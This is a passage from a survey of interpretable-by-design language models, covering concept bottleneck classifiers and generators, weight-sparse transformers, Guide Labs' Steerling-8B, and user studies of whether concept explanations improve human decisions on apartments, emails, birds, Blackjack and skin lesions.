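The classifier works much like a label-free concept bottleneck model for images. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A text-embedding model, used instead of CLIP, scores the examples on these concepts, and a layer of concept neurons learns from the scores. On four datasets, the classifier's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, and slightly higher on two.

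This accuracy depends on a correction step that uses each text's correct class. Before training, a program sets the text's score for a concept to zero if the concept belongs to a different class. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but it makes some concept labels wrong. For example, one negative review praises the lobster but complains about the price. If it were in the training data, its score for "amazing flavors" would be zero because that concept belongs to the positive class. The concept neurons therefore learn partly to recognise the class, much as an encoder trained on CUB's species-wide labels can learn to recognise the species.

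The concepts affect the predictions. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about high prices. For the other 560 or so, either that classification was wrong or the neuron was responding to something else.

The text generator feeds the activations of Llama 3 8B, an existing language model, into two parallel layers, one with named concepts and one with unnamed values. A linear output layer combines the two to score every token. The concepts are the classes of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. Because there are so few concepts, the unnamed layer has to supply nearly all the other information the output layer needs, and the output layer could learn to ignore the concepts.

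To prevent this, Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to remove concept information from the unnamed layer. They train a small linear classifier to predict the topic from the unnamed values, and they train the unnamed layer to make the classifier give every topic the same probability, 25% each for the four kinds of news. If this works, the model has to rely on the concept layer to favour words about sport over words about business. A linear classifier is a reasonable choice because the output layer is also linear.

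The table shows the results. Sun and colleagues steered the model by setting one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then used another classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another language model, and lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent writing.

| Dataset (number of concepts) | Steering success, no adversarial training | Steering success, with it | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, concept model |
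|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News (4) | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries (14) | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Adversarial training made steering much more successful on every dataset. However, perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp reviews, and on film reviews the adversarial training itself raised it from 59.2 to 116.2. Sun and colleagues call the perplexities similar because incoherent text can score around 500. The steering test measures only what happens when someone pushes a concept very hard, so it doesn't measure how much the concepts contribute to an ordinary prediction.

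Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and the other two make the reply harmless or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its replies matched the chosen setting 91% of the time. Anyone who can change the settings can also make the chatbot's replies toxic.

### Sparse networks without named concepts

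In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually fewer as training continued. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so it is harder for the model to spread one idea across many neurons.

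To measure whether this helped, the OpenAI researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected internal variables, that could do the task while every other variable was fixed at its average value. The circuit had to perform about as well as a model that gives the right answer a probability of 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

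The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 variables and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The copied value determines which mark the model writes there.

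Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. Among 50 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.04, and the model writes only one. The researchers predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and then confirmed that long lists cause it, even in the complete model. Long lists also caused the same kind of mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than giving a neuron a plausible name would be.

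However, the researchers studied only three circuits in this detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even the bracket circuit is hard to isolate. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and smaller components left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

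Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If the total number of parameters stays the same, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Making the model larger can improve both, but the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. They say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced systems.

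They therefore tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the two to work together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The sparse model is only a surrogate, but researchers can test its explanations by intervening on the original.

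Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can understand single weights without choosing a task first. They remove a weight, record which predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the word is a verb of speaking". They then let the weight operate only where the rule applies. If *L* is the average prediction error, the rule's score for recovery is

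recovery = 1 − (*L*_rule − *L*_normal)/(*L*_removed − *L*_normal).

Suppose the error is 2.000 normally, 2.010 without the weight, and 2.002 when the weight operates only where the rule applies. The recovery is then 0.8. If the weight operates only where the rule doesn't apply, the error might be 2.009 and the recovery 0.1. A rule passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75 and the second is at most 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would pass without explaining anything.

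About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in an OpenAI sparse model had a rule that worked reliably on new text. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same architecture trained on simple stories, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Testing on new text made a large difference. In Pythia-70m, another ordinary model, 12% of weights had a rule that worked on the text used to write it, but only 0.4% had one that worked reliably on new text.

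These results support the claim that sparsity makes weights easier to interpret, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't claim that it explains everything the weight does.

### How Steerling-8B chooses a token

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs returned to named concepts on a much larger scale. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens labelled with concepts from Atlas.

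Most language models write tokens one at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in any order, using the earlier blocks and any positions it has already filled. During training, the model learns to restore randomly masked tokens, so it comes to treat a mask as a position with no information.

This gives researchers a sound way to test which words in a prompt mattered, by masking a word and measuring how far the output's score falls. An ordinary language model may respond arbitrarily to a blank. Guide Labs instead uses integrated gradients on a path from the mask to the word. Madsen and colleagues say the model was trained on the states along this path, but training includes only the two ends. Masking the word directly is therefore a safer test.

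The concept module comes between the main network and the output layer. The main network produces a list of activations *h* at each position. One small network estimates from *h* how strongly each named concept is present, and another does the same for about 100,000 unnamed "unknown" concepts that the model learns during training. Each concept has a learned vector. The module multiplies each vector by the concept's strength and adds up the results. In the finished model, the module uses at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts at a time.

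The residual is the part of *h* that the concepts leave out. The output layer is linear, so the logit for any token is exactly Σ *φ*_c + *ρ*, the sum of the concepts' contributions plus the residual's. Suppose the logit for "goal" is 6.0, with 3.1 from a concept for football, 1.4 from a second concept and 1.5 from the residual. Removing the football concept lowers the logit to 6.0 − 3.1 = 2.9, and calculating this doesn't require running the model again.

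How removing a concept affects the choice of word also depends on the other tokens. If "target" had a logit of 4.0 and the football concept contributed 0.5 of it, removing the concept would lower "target" to 3.5, and "goal" would trail it by 0.6 instead of leading by 2.0.

As in PRISM, the sum would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless, so Madsen and colleagues use four training penalties, or losses, to make the concepts useful.

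The first is the usual penalty for failing to restore masked tokens. The second penalises mistakes about named concepts. The labels apply to passages of several sentences, so the training program combines the model's estimates for the masked tokens in each passage:

probability of the concept in the passage = 1 − Π(1 − *k*_t),

where *k*_t is the estimate at token *t*. If the estimates at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. One confident token is enough, so the model can learn for itself where in the passage the concept occurs.

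The third penalty trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the named ones leave out, which keeps the residual small. The fourth discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the named ones. Guide Labs also randomly drops the residual during training so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. It raised the drop rate from 10% to 30% in the last stage of training before instruction tuning.

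To prevent leakage, training replaced the model's estimates of the named concepts with the labels, as independent training does in an ordinary concept bottleneck. It did this every time at first, half the time by the end of the main training stage, and never by the end of the next stage. Phasing out the labels prepares the model for ordinary use, when there are none, but it also removes the protection against leakage. Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics don't measure leakage directly.

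### Steering with a concept

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, Guide Labs doesn't simply raise the concept's contribution in the final sum. It adds the concept's direction *e*_c, which is its vector scaled to length 1, to the activations in several layers of the main network:

*h* ← *h* + *γe*_c, where *γ* = *τ*/(largest effect of *e*_c on any token's logit).

Here *τ* is the desired size of the effect. If *τ* is 8 and one unit of the direction raises its most affected token by 2, then *γ* is 4. With this adjustment, the same *τ* has about equally strong effects for every concept.

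Suppressing a concept by subtracting its direction lowers the logits of words associated with the concept, but also raises the logits of words whose vectors point the opposite way. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed academic publishing this way, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the concept's positive contributions at the output layer, in addition to making the change to the main network.

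The exact arithmetic of the concept module doesn't apply to this kind of steering. A change to an early layer passes through the rest of the opaque network before it reaches the module, so researchers have to run the model to see its effect. They steer ordinary models in the same way. Steerling-8B has the advantage that it already uses the concept's direction to make predictions, so they don't have to estimate one afterwards.

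At first, steering still did worse overall than describing the concept in the prompt. Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts after the main training run, and it had no effect at any strength for about a third of the less common ones. A language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Steering scored 1.07 for expression and 0.97 for quality, while prompting scored 0.91 and 1.59. On the harmonic mean of the two ratings, prompting scored 1.16 and steering 1.02.

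Madsen and colleagues attributed the poor results to the model never having encountered such changes in training. They added four short training phases in which they injected concepts into the model and rewarded it for detecting them and choosing related words. In a controlled comparison, this raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and hardly changed performance on standard benchmarks, which supports the general argument for acting early. The final base model scored 1.15, about the same as prompting the earlier version. Steering can still be useful when a developer wants a setting that users can't override with a prompt, but these scores don't show that it works better than prompting.

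### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concept module makes language models less capable as they grow. They trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, with and without the module, over three orders of magnitude of compute. Multiplying the compute by ten lowered the prediction error of left-to-right models by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. It lowered the error of diffusion models by about 11% without the module and 15% with it.

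The models with concepts improved faster as they grew, partly because the concept library put the smallest ones at a disadvantage. The library was the same size in every model, so it took up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a main network of 10 million, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. As this disadvantage shrinks, the models with concepts have less room to catch up with those without. The experiments are good evidence that the performance lost to the module did not grow over the range tested, but they don't show that the loss will disappear in much larger models.

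Steerling-8B's prediction error was 2.72, while curves fitted to the small models had predicted 2.61. It therefore typically gives the right token about 10% less probability than expected. The interpretability metrics also improved with compute. Madsen and colleagues report that named and unknown concepts overlap less than expected in Steerling-8B, with a score of 1.55 against a prediction of 2.16. But a second curve, which fitted the small diffusion models better, had predicted 0.62, and by that curve the concepts overlap much more than expected.

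The next table compares Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size. The first score column gives each model's average on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning, and the second gives its average on six benchmarks afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
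| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average, although each of the others used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The 10% figure is correct for the first column, where the other six models average 57.8. But in the second column, Steerling-8B is about 26% below the other five, which average 45.4. This larger gap matters more to most people, because they use models that follow instructions.

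These comparisons don't isolate how much interpretability hurts performance. Guide Labs took most of the other models' scores from published reports, and the tests may have differed. On one science benchmark, for example, OLMo 2's score before tuning is more than 26 points above every other model's. Steerling-8B was also trained with less compute and had some training problems unrelated to its concepts. Its main training run masked too many tokens and included too little mathematics and code. After 150 billion more tokens of corrected training, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14% to 44%. A much better test would compare Steerling-8B with a second model of the same size, trained on the same data without the concept module.

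None of the models in the table is a frontier system. Steerling-8B answered 46% of questions correctly on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%. Guide Labs has shown that a model with built-in concepts can do about as well as some early open models of its size. The claim that the same design could work in the most capable models is still an extrapolation.

### How much of a prediction the concepts explain

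According to Guide Labs, concepts carry 87.6% of Steerling-8B's predictions before instruction tuning. The figure comes from the formula

share = (|named| + |unknown|)/(|named| + |unknown| + |residual|),

where each term is the total contribution of that part to a token's logit, averaged over many predictions. The formula therefore counts unknown concepts as explained. If the second concept in the "goal" example were an unknown one, the share would be (3.1 + 1.4)/6.0, or 75%, but the named concept would account for only 52%. People can inspect an unknown concept and perhaps work out what it means, but this is the same task that they face with a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

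The residual has no names, but it isn't just noise. Removing it would automatically raise the share to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this in smaller models, but kept the residual because the models lost too much capability without it.

The names of the known concepts are only moderately reliable. A language model rated how well the names of a sample of concepts matched the words each concept makes most likely, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The score is informative because training didn't directly require those words to match the name. But it measures only a concept's effect on the output, not what activates the concept, so a football concept could make "goal" and "striker" more likely and still activate on any passage about a crowd.

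Guide Labs also offers to trace outputs to similar passages in the training data. The right passage was among the top ten search results in 96.8% of tests, but each test searched for a passage already in the index. The vectors in the index come from a separate embedding model, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's activations to match them. The results therefore don't directly show which passages Steerling-8B itself represents as similar.

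The largest gap in the explanation is the main network, which performs most of the computation before any concept appears. In the "goal" example, the decomposition shows that the football concept contributed 3.1 to the logit, but not how the network detected football, tracked which team was attacking or determined that the sentence needed a noun. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim people can understand the whole model. Such steps are closer to being explained in the weight-sparse models, but so far only for tasks as simple as closing a quotation mark.

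## Whether people decide better with an interpretable model

An explanation can be faithful to a model without helping the person who reads it. Someone who identifies sparrows with a model they can read might learn to predict its output for a new bird or notice when its output is wrong. They might also name more birds correctly than they would alone, and learn to trust the model to the right degree, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

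A design can provide one of these benefits without the others. A model that answers "Savannah" for every photograph is perfectly predictable but no help. An opaque model that is right 99% of the time would improve most people's answers, even if nobody could predict its output. A study that measures one benefit is therefore weak evidence about the other three.

### Predicting the model's output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and nearly always the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. In the first three experiments, some people had a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. Some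 could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price.

In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed best, and those who could see the eight-feature model's weights guessed worst. People who couldn't see any weights fell in between.

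Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy it. Yet people with the readable two-feature model strayed from its predictions about as far as people with the hidden eight-feature model. The third experiment checked this with another measure. If *u*₁ is a person's first estimate, *m* the model's prediction and *u*₂ the person's final estimate, then

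weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁|/|*m* − *u*₁|.

Someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The two groups again did not differ significantly.

With concepts, people also have to judge whether each concept is present. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to tick the concepts they could see in photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. A program used a weighted sum of the ticks to score each of four possible labels. A linear label predictor works the same way, but these weights had been fitted to the outputs of an opaque classifier that was already trained. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each label instead.

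| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would give 25%. In the concept groups, each person's prediction was the label that scored highest given the concepts they ticked. The study used only photographs for which the correct ticks lead to the model's actual output, so perfect recognition would have given 100%, and the shortfall of about a third comes from people misjudging the concepts. The concept groups' advantage over the people who saw examples was small relative to the standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

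Ramaswamy and colleagues offered people explanations with 4 to 64 concepts and showed them how often each explanation matched the model. Of these people, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The 112 attributes in CUB are far more than most people want to read. Bogani and colleagues cite this study as a reason for giving their sparrow model only six attributes.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

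The apartment model adds $350,000 to the predicted price for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this to invent an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, where the two extra bathrooms raise the prediction by $700,000. People who could see the bathroom weight had enough information to spot the problem, but in the first two experiments their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the weight.

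In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but visible weights made no significant difference among people who read a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimates first, flagging unusual cases and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

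An invented apartment has no true price, so this test measures only how far people moved from an implausible prediction. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people in the first two experiments who saw the weights also made larger errors. People with no model did better on that apartment than people with one. The participants were not property experts, and every experiment used the same kind of linear model, so the result may not apply to surveyors or decision trees. It does refute the assumption that seeing how a model works automatically helps people catch errors.

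### Deciding more accurately

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test of concept bottleneck models as decision aids, with 705 participants after exclusions. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. The email model's six concepts were a problem alert, time pressure, a request to open an attachment, an update notification, an operational tone and a request to reply. These email concepts are open to interpretation. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts in both studies independently and agreed on 74% of the labels for emails and 90% for birds.

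Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned most participants to one of four levels of support. Each participant classified ten items without feedback, and the researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of them. The table gives the percentage of items that participants classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds the model classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
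| Model's label | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three forms of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. With birds, both concept groups did significantly better than unaided people, while the label-only group did not. But the concept groups did not differ significantly from the label-only group, so this isn't evidence that concepts help more than a label alone.

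In both studies, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them strengthens the case for concepts in the bird study, where the rest reached 86% accuracy, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. In the email study, excluding them did not change the conclusions about accuracy. People with editable concepts changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones in the bird study, compared with 22% and 9% in the email study.

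People who choose to edit may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since the same self-selection didn't help with emails. But care may help more when the marks are easy to see, so the email result doesn't rule this explanation out.

The instructions could also explain some of the concept groups' gain over the other groups. Everyone in the bird study saw three example photographs of each species, but only the concept groups read a list of the marks that indicate each species. That list could have helped them even if the model's concept detections were useless. Giving the list to everyone would separate its effect from that of the detections.

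The bird study also lost 38% of its recruits, mostly because unaided people failed attention checks. If the unaided people who remained were unusually attentive, the study would understate the benefit of support. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 recruits, but the results were the same when they analysed only those 400.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied 104 people playing Blackjack, split into groups of 13. A concept bottleneck model suggested moves, and its concepts included the total of the player's cards. Showing players the concepts raised their share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting players also edit the concepts brought no significant further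 gain.

### Trusting the model to the right degree

Support that helps people when the model is right can lead them to worse decisions when the model is wrong. The bird figures imply that unaided people correctly classified roughly 70% of the birds the model got wrong, compared with only about 50–60% for the aided groups. These differences were not statistically significant, but they are what we would expect if people sometimes gave up a correct answer to follow the model.

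When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. Those who saw the concepts did about as well as unaided people, so the concepts seem to have offset the influence of the wrong label without making people better at classifying emails. People who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails.

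People's stated trust is a poor guide to their behavior. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the readable two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but followed it no more closely. In Bogani and colleagues' studies, the overall trust score did not differ between the groups with support, though people who had edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. That could be a reasonable reaction to seeing its mistakes. Wrong concepts might also make people reject a correct label, and an exploratory analysis of the bird data weakly supports this among people who could see the concepts but not edit them.

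Furby and colleagues also studied trust among 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth, using a concept bottleneck model that was right on seven. The doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time when they edited no concepts, and with its original diagnosis 66% of the time when they did edit. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70%.

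However, doctors may have edited concepts on the images where they already doubted the model. An agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy also doesn't show that they trusted it on the right images. Suppose the model is right on seven images out of ten, and a doctor agrees with it on seven. All ten of the doctor's diagnoses are correct if those are the seven the model got right, but only four are correct if they include all three it got wrong. In the study, doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and those who never did were right 78.0% of the time.

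Edits changed the model's diagnosis only 14 times out of 93. They often improved the accuracy of the concept values but not of the diagnosis, unlike the corrections by simulated experts in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighs the concepts differently from doctors. The doctors also usually edited only two or three of the 22 concepts on an image, which may have been too few.

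### Few studies of experts or rival explanations

Every doctor in that study saw concepts and could edit them, so the study can't show whether either feature helped. Bogani and colleagues still describe user studies of concept bottleneck models as limited. They single out only two earlier studies of concept-based explanations that measured people's performance. One is by Furby and colleagues. The other used games and tested whether people played better on their own afterwards, which makes it a study of teaching. There is very little evidence on whether these models improve diagnosis.

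Direct comparisons with post-hoc explanations are just as scarce. The half of the doctors who saw saliency maps alongside the concepts were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the others. With six people in each group, the difference was not significant. The maps were also tested as an addition to the concepts, not as an alternative. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concepts with examples, but both explained the same opaque model, and participants predicted its output instead of making their own decisions.

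A fair comparison would give one group a concept bottleneck model and another an equally accurate opaque model with post-hoc explanations from a method such as LIME, then count each group's correct decisions. None of these studies did that, so the claim that people decide better with interpretable models than with post-hoc explanations is largely untested.

### Transparent to whom

Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. A model is transparent if people can see how it works, but to comprehend it they must also reason correctly about what they see, using their knowledge of the subject and of how such models work. Sokol and Vogt cite a finding that people tend to assume the feature in a decision tree's first question is the most important, which can be wrong. Suppose a tree first asks whether an applicant's oldest account is over ten years old.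 If it is, the tree predicts default after more than three missed payments, and if not, after more than two. The first question changes the prediction only for applicants with exactly three missed payments, and the number of missed payments alone determines it for everyone else.

An algorithm can do some of the reasoning, for example by finding the smallest change to an applicant's details that would have changed a decision tree's output. But Sokol and Vogt point out that a transparent model limits the choice of explanations, because they have to come from the model's own structure, which engineers may understand even when patients don't.

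One reply is that not every user has to understand the model if experts can check it for them. Sokol and Vogt themselves accept that people with the right knowledge can scrutinise such models. In the apartment experiments, the weights distracted participants while they were making decisions, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had been able to see beforehand from the same weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They designed the unusual apartments around this weakness, which they say would have been harder to find in an opaque model.

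This supports publishing a model's workings for auditors even if its everyday users see only a prediction and a warning about unusual cases. Publishing them helps less with a concept bottleneck model, because experts can read the weights of a linear label predictor but still have to test the encoder on photographs.
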